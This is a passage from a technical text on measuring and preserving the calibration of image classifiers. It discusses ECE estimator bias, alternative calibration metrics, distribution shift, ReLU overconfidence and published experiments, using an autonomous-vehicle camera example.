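This bias is hard to measure on a real network because nobody knows its true calibration error. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) used simulation instead. They took ten published sets of outputs, from four network designs and three image collections, and fitted two curves to each, showing how often each score occurs and the accuracy at each score. Each pair of curves defines an artificial model whose true error can be calculated. They then drew 1,000 test samples from each model and compared several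 estimators with the true value, using squared gaps to give very poor calibration more weight.

The bias was largest when the model was perfectly calibrated, which is the case a developer hopes to demonstrate. Even with 5,000 outputs, the standard estimate could be off by two percentage points. With 200 outputs, an estimate of 12% could come from a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. In a separate simulation, Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a miscalibration of 2% takes more than 10,000 outputs, and that with fewer than 500, one can reliably detect only errors above 10%. A test set of 400 night images is therefore far too small to show that the camera's scores are calibrated at night to within a few points.

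Changing the bins helps, because networks tend to give most outputs scores near 1, and bins of equal width then put nearly all the outputs in the top bin and only a few in each of the others. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of outputs, had lower bias for all three binned estimators they tested. But an equal-mass bin can become very wide where outputs are scarce, as Nixon and colleagues acknowledge. For the camera, one bin might run from 0.6 to 0.93 and mix labels on both sides of the threshold.

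Two further corrections build on this. The debiased estimator calculates how much of the gap in each bin would come from noise alone, and subtracts it. Roelofs and colleagues propose ECEsweep, which starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. Its average bias was about a third lower than the debiased estimator's on realistic models, though the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated ones. ECEsweep relies on true accuracy rising with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues treat exceptions as artefacts and assume that the data have not shifted, so the method is least trustworthy on data from a new environment.

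### When the estimator decides which method wins

Engineers often choose a recalibration method by comparing ECEs, so a flawed estimate can lead them to a worse design. Roelofs and colleagues compared temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function from old scores to new ones) on each of their ten networks. The method with the lowest standard ECE estimate was also the one with the lowest true error on three networks. With ECEsweep, the two matched on seven. The true error was itself estimated from fitted curves, so these counts measure agreement with a good model of it.

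Nixon and colleagues had already found such reversals in 2019. They defined 32 versions of calibration error by combining five choices:

- equal-width or equal-mass bins
- the top probability only, or all probabilities
- pooled classes or separate ones
- including or dropping very small probabilities
- absolute or squared gaps

They then used each version to rank eight recalibration methods on one network trained on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling came first under ordinary ECE. When they changed only the bins, from equal width to equal mass, temperature scaling fell to fifth and isotonic regression rose from fifth to second. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences were, so some of these places may be near ties.

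Nixon and colleagues also compared ordinary histogram binning, which pools all classes, with a variant that fits separate bins for each class. On ImageNet, the pooled method seemed far better by ordinary ECE, with 0.015 against 0.083 for the variant. When they measured the error separately for each class, the pooled method did worse, with 0.181 against 0.156. Histogram binning adjusts the scores to remove almost exactly the gaps that ECE measures, so a low ECE afterwards is weak evidence that it worked.

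Equal-mass bins also made the rankings more stable. As the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width ones. Nixon and colleagues recommend using equal-mass bins, measuring each class separately and squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy. This is sensible advice for comparing methods, but the resulting score still doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

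### What the alternatives can support

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 major metrics. The table shows several of them for Models A and B. Where a metric needs bins, each distinct score is its own bin.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | What a good value supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.03 | The average gap is small |
| Cumulative range | 0.03 | 0.03 | No range of scores adds much to the total gap |
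| Smooth calibration error | 0.03 | 0.03 | Slightly different scores would be calibrated |
| Test-based calibration error | 10% | 100% | Few scores conflict significantly with the labels |
| Brier reliability term | 0.009 | 0.0009 | Large gaps are rare |
| Entropic calibration difference | +0.066 | −0.088 | Overconfidence does not outweigh underconfidence |
| Calibrated size ratio | 1.3 | 0.4 | Errors are no more common overall than the scores imply |

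Cumulative measures need no bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues sort the outputs by score, subtract each score from 1 if the label is right or from 0 if it is wrong, and plot the running total divided by $N$. The line falls where the model is overconfident and rises where it is underconfident. For Model A, the line falls by 0.03 over the first 1,000 outputs and then stays level, while for Model B it climbs steadily to 0.03. The cumulative range is the distance between the line's highest and lowest points. If Model A were perfectly calibrated, its expected range would be about 0.002, so chance cannot explain a range of 0.03.

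Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also prove that these measures approach zero for a perfectly calibrated model as the sample grows, whereas a binned error does not if the engineer keeps narrowing the bins so that each holds only a limited number of outputs. This makes the cumulative range a good test of whether a model is miscalibrated. In a safety argument, the plot is more useful than the range because only the plot shows the direction of the miscalibration. The range is also divided by all $N$ outputs, so it hides miscalibration in rare groups much as ECE does.

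Smooth calibration error deals with the sudden jumps that occur when a score crosses the edge of a bin. It is the largest value of

$$E\bigl[w(\hat{P})\,(Z-\hat{P})\bigr],$$

where $Z$ is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, and $w$ is any weighting between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than the score does. Lane lists this stability as the main advantage of metrics that use smooth curves: a small change in the scores makes only a small change in the result. For the model with scores of 0.52 and 0.58, smooth calibration error is about 0.017, well below the 0.465 that split bins give. That is reasonable in one sense, since moving every score to 0.55 would calibrate the model. For a safety argument, it means that a low value is a statement about the scores' numerical accuracy and not about what happens on either side of a threshold.

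In *TCE* (2023), Matsubara, Tax and colleagues proposed test-based calibration error, the percentage of outputs whose score conflicts significantly with the labels in its bin, according to a binomial test. They were concerned about rare classes. Suppose the camera gives "obstructed" a share of 0.0001 on roads of which 1% are obstructed. The gap is less than 0.01, but obstructions are a hundred times as common as the share implies. On a benchmark of web pages with one rare class, Matsubara and colleagues found that a logistic regression had an ECE of 0.0044, even though 40% of its predictions deviated significantly from the observed frequencies. Roelofs and colleagues use TCE to mean true calibration error, so a report should write the name out.

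The measure is good for detecting an ECE that is small only because the probabilities are small, but significance depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the gap. Lane notes that with a large enough sample, a test will reject any real model, and with very few images it will reject almost none. The measure also makes the dangerous camera model, Model A, look better than Model B. Model A gets 10%, while Model B gets 100% because all of its scores are significantly too low.

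The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, here $(\hat{P}-Z)^2$. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected result by reporting true probabilities. It splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each score differs from overall accuracy, so it is zero for a model that gives every output the same score. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. For the two models:

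$$\text{Brier}_A = 0.0090 - 0.0137 + 0.0466 = 0.0419$$

$$\text{Brier}_B = 0.0009 - 0 + 0.0196 = 0.0205$$

Squaring makes Model A's reliability term ten times as large as Model B's, though their ECEs are equal. The resolution term shows that only Model A's scores separate good labels from bad ones, which ECE does not measure at all. The total Brier score is hard to interpret alone because it mixes calibration with accuracy. Lane also warns that the decomposition needs several outputs with the same score. If all scores differ, the reliability term equals the whole Brier score, so for a neural network the engineer has to go back to binning the scores.

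The square root of the Brier score is an upper bound on the calibration error, and computing it requires no bins. Lane reports a recommendation to give it alongside other metrics when samples are small. The bound is loose, since for Model A it is 0.20 and the true root-mean-square gap is 0.095.

### Measures that separate overconfidence from underconfidence

The entropic calibration difference of Sumler and colleagues comes from target tracking, where engineers consider an overconfident position estimate much worse than an overcautious one. With two classes, it is

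$$\text{ECD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{P}_i - Z_i)\,\log\frac{\hat{P}_i}{1-\hat{P}_i}.$$

A positive ECD indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The logarithm gives more weight to gaps at high scores. Sumler and colleagues tested ECD on a network that predicts which telephone customers will cancel. ECE was 0.035, below its significance threshold of 0.067, so by that test the network showed no miscalibration. ECD was 0.042, well above its threshold of 0.024, and the reliability diagram showed overconfidence at the higher scores. On the income data, after recalibration with a fitted logistic curve (Platt scaling), ECE was significant and ECD was not, because the remaining error was mostly underconfidence.

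Sumler and colleagues say that ECD penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. This is true of single outputs, since a wrong label at 0.95 adds far more to ECD than a right one subtracts. But averaged over many outputs with the same score, overconfidence changes ECD by the same amount as an equal degree of underconfidence.

The calibrated size ratio of Martin-Maroto and colleagues uses only the wrong labels:

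$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,\hat{Y}_i \neq Y_i} \frac{1}{1-\hat{P}_i}$$

The CSR is the actual error rate divided by the error rate that the score implies, averaged over all outputs. For Model A, the ratio is 1 for nine tenths of the outputs and 4 for the rest, which gives a CSR of 1.3. A calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1, and higher values indicate overconfidence. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that a model that makes any errors can have an ECE below $1/N$ and an arbitrarily large CSR. For example, if a model gives 10,000 outputs a score of 0.999999 and one is wrong, its ECE is about 0.0001 and its CSR is 100.

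They also tested the ratio on 15 real datasets with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 on two datasets with the original scores, on ten after isotonic regression, and on none after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression did so badly because it assigns a score of exactly 1 to its top step if every calibration example in that step happens to be right. Any later error at that score is one to which the model gave zero probability. An engineer who recalibrated the camera this way might lower its ECE but create the confident errors that the fallback can't catch.

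CSR is closer to what a hazard analysis needs than anything else in the table, but it has weaknesses. The paper describes its detection of overconfidence as nearly perfect, yet only 30% of trials exceeded three standard deviations for one overconfident simulated model with scores clustered at both extremes. The paper's "risk probability" is one minus a p-value, not the probability that the model is overconfident. The ratio is also fragile when scores are near 1, since one mislabelled test image with a score of 0.9999 adds 1.0 to the CSR of a 10,000-image test.

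Both measures can also hide overconfidence in one group of outputs when another group is underconfident. Pooling the outputs of Models A and B gives a CSR of 0.85 and an ECD of −0.011. Both values indicate underconfidence overall, even though 1,000 of the 20,000 labels are wrong four times as often as their score implies. Errors in opposite directions can even cancel to give an ECD of zero, which Lane describes as perfect calibration.

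### What to report in place of a single ECE

For a design with a threshold, the most useful evidence is a plain count of errors by score:

| Model and score | Outputs | Errors the scores imply | Errors found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 0.99 | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Model A, 0.90 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 4.0 |
| Model B, 0.95 | 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 0.4 |

For a real model, each row of the table should cover a range of scores instead of a single value. One range should begin at the threshold, so that no row mixes accepted and rejected outputs. The engineer should make a separate table for each combination of predicted label and listed condition, such as "clear" at night. The engineer then counts the errors in the rows at or above the threshold and uses that count to calculate the one-sided bound on accepted outputs and, later, the remaining error rate.

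Each row also needs an upper confidence limit on its error rate. With 400 errors in 1,000 outputs, the 95% limit is about 43%. With 10 errors in 100 outputs at a score of 0.9, the observed error rate matches the score exactly, but the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. These limits assume independent images, so the engineer should count scenes instead of successive video frames.

For sensor fusion, the analyst also needs the size of the gaps in both directions. A reliability diagram with the number of outputs in each bin shows these gaps, and separate totals for overconfidence and underconfidence summarise them. The cumulative plot helps check whether binning has hidden any gaps.

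If a safety case still quotes ECE, it should state the number and type of bins, whether the calculation used the predicted label or a fixed class, and the number of test outputs. It should also give the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on the same scores. An engineer can estimate this by randomly marking each output right or wrong, using its score as the probability of being right, then recalculating ECE, and repeating this many times. In tests by Sumler and colleagues, an ECE of 0.025 on the income data was significant because it exceeded the threshold of 0.011 for that data, but a larger ECE of 0.035 on the telephone data was not significant.

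## Why a calibrated score stops being calibrated when the data change

A count of errors at each score describes the images in the test set and may not describe next winter's, because a model is calibrated only relative to a population of inputs and labels. Writing out the definition shows what can change. Let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the model's label for input $x$ is right. The accuracy of all outputs with score $p$ is the average of $Q$ over the inputs that receive that score:

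$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = \sum_x Q(x)\,P(x \mid \hat{P}=p)$$

This accuracy can change even if the model's weights stay the same, because both factors on the right depend on the data. If the relation between images and correct labels changes, so does $Q(x)$. If some kinds of image become more common, the mix of inputs that receive each score changes.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Covariate shift changes how often each input occurs but leaves $Q(x)$ unchanged. If a model's score equals $Q(x)$ for every input, then each input with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of a correct label, and any mix of such inputs has an accuracy of 90%. For two-class problems, *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that such a model stays calibrated, provided the new inputs are all of kinds that could occur in the training data. The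 paper also states more loosely that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only the inputs shift. This is false under the paper's own definition of perfect calibration, which averages over inputs with the same score, whereas the theorem assumes a correct score for each input.

The day and night classifier is a counterexample to the looser statement. It gives every output a score of 0.95, and its accuracy is 0.99 by day and 0.59 at night. If a share $n$ of its inputs are night images, its overall accuracy is

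$$0.99(1-n) + 0.59n = 0.99 - 0.40n.$$

When 10% of the images are taken at night, the model's accuracy is 0.95, which matches its confidence. When the share of night images rises to 50%, accuracy falls to 0.79 but confidence stays at 0.95. At that confidence, about 500 of 10,000 labels should be wrong, but 2,100 are. The model is still as accurate as before on day images (0.99) and on night images (0.59), but more of the images now come from the harder condition. With no night images, accuracy would be 0.99 and the model would be underconfident.

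The version calibrated separately for day and night, with scores of 0.99 and 0.59, would stay calibrated at any mix of the two because its average confidence would change along with its accuracy. With an equal mix, both would fall to 0.79.

The accuracy at a given score can change more when $Q$ varies more among the inputs that share the score, which is the same variation that produces grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give the example of two subgroups of patients with a cancer-risk score of 0.6. Everyone in the first subgroup has cancer, and 20% of the second do. If the subgroups are equally large, 60% of the patients have cancer and the score is calibrated. At a clinic where 90% of the patients with this score belong to the second subgroup, only 28% would have cancer.

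Some changes in the inputs do not affect calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves that under covariate shift, the accuracy at a score stays the same exactly when the average true probability among inputs with that score stays the same. In the paper's example, the input is a single number, and both the score and the true probability depend on its size but not its sign, so the calibration error does not change when the inputs move from mostly negative to mostly positive. Likewise, if left and right bends were equally hard for the camera and received equal scores, a route with more left bends would not change its calibration.

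This condition is much weaker than requiring the old and new inputs to match, but checking it means knowing the true probabilities for the new inputs. Dong and colleagues estimate these probabilities with an extra output layer trained on the old data, and those estimates can also be wrong on new inputs.

### When the classes become more or less common

Label shift changes only the proportions of obstructed and clear roads. Let $s$ be the share that the camera gives to "obstructed", and let $\pi$ be the proportion of roads that are obstructed. By Bayes' rule,

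$$\frac{P(\text{obstructed} \mid s)}{P(\text{clear} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{obstructed})}{P(s \mid \text{clear})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right depends only on what each class looks like, so it stays the same. The second changes from $\pi/(1-\pi)$ to $\pi'/(1-\pi')$, and the correct odds change in proportion:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

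Suppose engineers calibrated the camera on data in which half the roads were obstructed. Of 1,000 calibration images with a score of 0.9, 900 show an obstruction and 100 do not. If only 5% of roads are obstructed in use, obstructed roads are a tenth as common as in the calibration data and clear roads are 1.9 times as common. That leaves 90 obstructed roads against 190 clear ones, so the probability of an obstruction at this score falls to 90/280, or about 0.32. Equivalently, the odds fall from 9 to $9 \times 1/19 \approx 0.47$.

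| Obstructed roads in use | "Obstructed" scored 0.9 is right | "Clear" scored 0.9 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

When obstructions become rarer, the vehicle brakes unnecessarily more often, but its "clear" labels become more reliable. The danger comes when obstructions become more common, because "clear" labels then become less reliable. If engineers calibrated the camera where 1% of roads were obstructed and the vehicle moves to a district where 10% are, the odds that the road is obstructed rise elevenfold for each "clear" label. A "clear" label scored 0.999 is then wrong about once in 92 times instead of once in 1,000.

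Developers sometimes create such a gap on purpose. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) note that many medical models are trained on data with more balanced classes than occur in the clinic. They express the same correction as a multiplication of the odds. For more than two classes, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) multiplies each class's predicted probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, and the results must then be rescaled to sum to 1.

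With two classes, the correction needs only a score that was calibrated on average, because the distribution of scores within each class does not change. In this respect label shift is easier to handle than covariate shift. But the analyst has to know the new class frequency, and each class must look the same as it did in the calibration data. If the obstructions in that data were mostly parked lorries and roadworks add cones and barriers, the first factor in the equation changes too.

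Label shift leaves ranking between the two classes intact. Van Amsterdam proves that at any threshold on $s$, the share of obstructed roads that score above it and the share of clear roads that score below it both stay the same. The paper links this to the direction of causation. When the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms or an obstruction causes the image, a new setting typically changes the class frequencies, which upsets calibration but not ranking. When the inputs cause the outcome, as with cholesterol and later heart attacks, a new setting changes the inputs instead, so ranking tends to change while calibration can hold.

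van Amsterdam tested the half of this theory that concerns ranking on 1,170 later validations of 342 heart-disease models. Ranking performance varied about eight times as much for models that predict future outcomes as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, however, and the data included no measures of calibration. Reviews of diagnostic tests also find that their detection rates vary with how common the disease is, so pure label shift is an idealisation. One practical inference is still useful: if both calibration and ranking are unchanged at a second test site, the site was probably too similar to the first to test much.

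### When the right label changes

Concept shift changes $Q(x)$. Suppose the camera labelled 10,000 images "clear" with a score of 0.99, and 100 of those labels were wrong. The vehicle's operator then decides that standing water counts as an obstruction. If 200 of the correctly labelled images show standing water, 300 labels are wrong under the new rule. Accuracy drops to 0.97, but the scores stay at 0.99 because the images haven't changed.

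No adjustment based on the inputs alone can reveal a change in the correct labels when the inputs stay the same. If two situations have identical images but different correct labels, a procedure that uses only the images, or anything calculated from them such as logits and scores, gives the same result in both, so it is wrong in at least one. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the extreme case in which all cats become "dogs" and all dogs "cats" while the pictures stay the same.

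Knowing the overall frequency of each label would not be enough either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) constructs two relations between a pair of inputs and a target, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$, each with added noise. With 50,000 samples, a statistical test found no difference in the distribution of either the inputs or the targets, although the relation between them had changed.

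Unlabelled data also may not reveal which kind of shift has occurred. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that unlabelled data determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy only if further assumptions leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels. In their example, the same change in the inputs could be either covariate shift or label shift, and the classifier's error rate would differ between the two.

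The same ambiguity affects calibration. Suppose half the roads in the calibration data are obstructed, and a dark shape appears in 90% of images of obstructed roads and 10% of images of clear ones. The correct score for "obstructed" when there is a dark shape is then 0.9. In use, the proportion of images with a dark shape drops from 50% to 14%, and the images fit covariate shift and label shift equally well. Under covariate shift, 0.9 is still correct, but under label shift, 5% of roads are now obstructed and the correct score is 0.32.

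Changes such as nightfall can also combine both kinds of shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) points out that this combination invalidates the assumptions behind the usual corrections.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

Training does little to constrain a model's scores on unfamiliar inputs, so they depend on how the model extrapolates. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They prove that, for a large class of these networks, multiplying almost any input $x$ by a large enough factor $\alpha$ brings the confidence in some class as close to 1 as one likes.

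The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the point can't leave one and later return. Since there are finitely many regions, the point must eventually stay in one.

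In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ are fixed. The gap between the leading class and any other therefore grows linearly with $\alpha$, and the softmax score of the leading class approaches 1. If the gap between "clear" and "obstructed" were $0.5\alpha - 3$, the score would be 0.88 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.999 at $\alpha = 20$. Temperature scaling only delays this, because the gap divided by $T$ still grows without limit.

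The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU units, and max or average pooling. It also requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ within a region, because the gap between those classes could then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider such a match hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. A more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to the camera, though it could apply to a sensor whose readings aren't clipped.

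Hein and colleagues also tested image networks by multiplying random noise images by increasing factors until confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour photographs. When they forced the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. The effect was milder on real but unfamiliar pictures. A network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.95 on its own test images. All its labels for the house numbers were wrong, because none of its classes fits a house number.

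As inputs move from familiar to wholly unfamiliar, a model's confidence often falls, but more slowly than its accuracy. Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, found this pattern in most models when they stretched images of digits by increasing amounts.

Not every classifier becomes nearly certain far from its training data. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, assigns nearly equal probability to all classes there. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence of ReLU networks mainly to using a single estimate of the weights and ignoring its uncertainty. Accounting for that uncertainty helps, but *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That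 Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that confidence far from the data may then level off at a constant that is below 1 but not necessarily low.

Layer normalisation is a common component that rescales the values inside a network. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully trained network within a fixed bound, however extreme the input. The proof assumes infinite width, which real networks don't have. A bounded output can also still give high confidence, since two logits that are never more than 5 apart allow a score of 0.993.

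### Why one temperature cannot correct these errors

Temperature scaling fits one constant to the whole calibration set, so it can correct only an error that is roughly the same across the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that it can't correct miscalibration that depends on the domain or the class.

For the day and night classifier, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.94 between the two logits. The correct daytime score of 0.99 would need a gap of 4.60, or $T = 0.64$, and the correct night score of 0.59 would need a gap of 0.36, or $T = 8.1$. On the original mix, with 10% night images, the best single value is $T = 1$, which leaves the scores unchanged. Refitting on a mix with 50% night images gives $T = 2.2$ and a score of 0.79 for every output. The scores are calibrated again on average, but they are 0.20 too low by day and 0.20 too high at night, and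 a threshold of 0.9 now rejects every label. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) makes the same objection in general terms, noting that a temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of both right and wrong predictions.

A single temperature also fails to correct for label shift, but for a different reason. In the earlier example, the share for "obstructed" should fall from 0.9 to 0.32, so the label should change to "clear", but temperature scaling never changes a label. The correct adjustment adds a constant to the gap between the logits, here $\log(1/19) \approx -2.94$.

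Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. Across 30 medical image tasks, calibration error generally grew as class frequencies moved away from those in the development data. Temperature scaling was not sufficient, but adding a fitted constant for each class and weighting the fit by the expected new frequencies kept the error close to zero. They found 53 papers that had used any of the same data, and only one mentioned recalibration.

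A single temperature can fail even without a shift. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, consider networks that are highly confident on every training example, even in regions where two classes overlap and each has a probability of one half. Raising the temperature lowers this confidence, but it spreads probability over all the classes, including those that are impossible for that input. They prove that with many classes and substantial overlap, the result is no better than random guessing, even if the engineer chooses the temperature knowing the true probabilities.

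## Testing vision models under shift: what the experiments found

Distribution shift can disrupt calibration in several ways, but only experiments show how large the errors become in real networks. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) established the design that later experiments followed. They trained networks on ordinary data, altered the test data by increasing amounts, and measured whether confidence fell along with accuracy.

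Their main tests used a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five intensities each, which gave 80 altered versions of each test set. The altered ImageNet images come from a public benchmark called ImageNet-C. The correct labels stayed the same, so Ovadia and colleagues could still calculate accuracy and ECE. They compared several sources of confidence scores:

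- the network's ordinary softmax output
- temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images
- dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results
- an ensemble, which averages ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights
- variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one value

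The table shows how ECE varied across the distorted test sets. A quarter of them had an ECE at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter had one at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
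| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling's median expected calibration error (ECE) looks adequate, but its upper-quartile ECE is nearly four times as high. Ovadia and colleagues found that ECE was low on original and slightly distorted images but became much higher as the distortion grew.

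These quartiles pool all five intensities. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) gives the figures by intensity, using the predictions that Ovadia and colleagues released. For the CIFAR-10 network's softmax scores, average ECE rose from 4.6% on the original images to 9.8%, 13.9%, 18.3%, 23.6% and 31.5% as the intensity increased. The paper also tests a variant of temperature scaling that chooses the temperature by a different criterion. The variant cut ECE by more than half on the original images, from 4.6% to 2.1%, but only from 31.5% to 27.7% at the highest intensity, so an engineer who checked only the original images would overestimate its benefit under shift.

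Ensembles did best on the distorted photographs. Separately trained networks tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on strange ones, so averaging their predictions lowers the confidence score on the strange images, as it should. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the benefit came simply from having more weights by doubling the number of filters in single networks, but this did not improve calibration under medium or strong distortion. Five members gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, but they still need about five times as much computation per image as a single network, which matters in a vehicle.

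Later experiments on other networks had similar results. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) reports that a single pretrained network's ECE rose from 4% to 10% on ImageNet-C, while an ensemble's stayed at about 1–2%. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested recalibration methods on distorted CIFAR-100 images and reports that every method's calibration error rose steadily as the distortion grew more intense.

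Ensembles did not have an advantage on every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, simulating shift by randomly replacing some of its input categories. Temperature scaling worsened calibration slightly, raising median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%, and the ensemble's median was 10.0%. Variational inference did best on rotated and displaced handwritten digits, but they could not get it to work well on ImageNet, so a method's success on an easy dataset was a poor guide to its success elsewhere.

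### Confidence on wholly unfamiliar inputs

Ovadia and colleagues also tested their networks on inputs that belonged to none of the available classes. Most methods gave high-confidence predictions when the digit classifiers were shown letters. The ranking of methods depended on the kind of shift. Temperature scaling had done worse than ensembles on distorted images, but it spread the probabilities most evenly across the classes when the CIFAR-10 networks were shown house numbers.

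In their hardest test, they trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the labels with a score of at least 0.9 were right, so a threshold of 0.9 did not exclude all the unknown bacteria. The figure depends on the share of unknown bacteria in the mixture, since every label for those is wrong.

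### Newer models and the move towards underconfidence

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether newer designs had the same problems. They measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet, ImageNet-C and several sets of naturally different images, including drawings, sculptures and photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them. Calibration still worsened with distortion, but more slowly in two designs that don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters of older image networks. One of the two designs was the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to each other. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under strong distortion.

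Minderer and colleagues also found that the model families that best combined accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also did so on the shifted collections. They concluded that one can "reasonably hope" for good calibration under unanticipated shifts too. This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that better calibration on the original test set usually did not carry over to shifted data. But Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared methods applied to the same network design, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared designs, which also differed greatly in accuracy.

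By 2025, Hekler and colleagues had found that three large pretrained models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. They also tested these models and three older ones under shift, using 95 distorted versions of ImageNet and two natural shifts. One of the natural shifts was ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs gathered by the original procedure. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points for the newer models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

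Under shift, the newer models' accuracy fell faster than their confidence, as it did for the older models, but the newer models started out underconfident. For example, if a model starts 9 points underconfident and a shift lowers its accuracy by 10 points more than its confidence, it ends 1 point overconfident. If an engineer has first recalibrated the model to remove the underconfidence, the same shift leaves it 10 points overconfident.

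Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in practice. At the two highest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with the unscaled scores. Recalibration also hurt ConvNeXt on the photographs that an older network had misclassified, although it helped on ImageNet-V2. Still, the newer models had lower ECE after recalibration than the older ones, including under severe shift. The camera vehicle slows down more often than necessary when its model is underconfident, so an engineer who removes the underconfidence also removes a safety margin.

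Results also vary for models that match images to text descriptions. Minderer and colleagues found one such model, CLIP, well calibrated for its accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the raw similarity scores of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, as so evenly spread that the models are underconfident until an engineer applies a small temperature. Whether these models are overconfident or underconfident therefore depends partly on how the engineer converts similarity scores into probabilities. In *M-PFT* (2026), a model of this type without task-specific training had an average ECE of only 3.92% across four natural shifts of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions.

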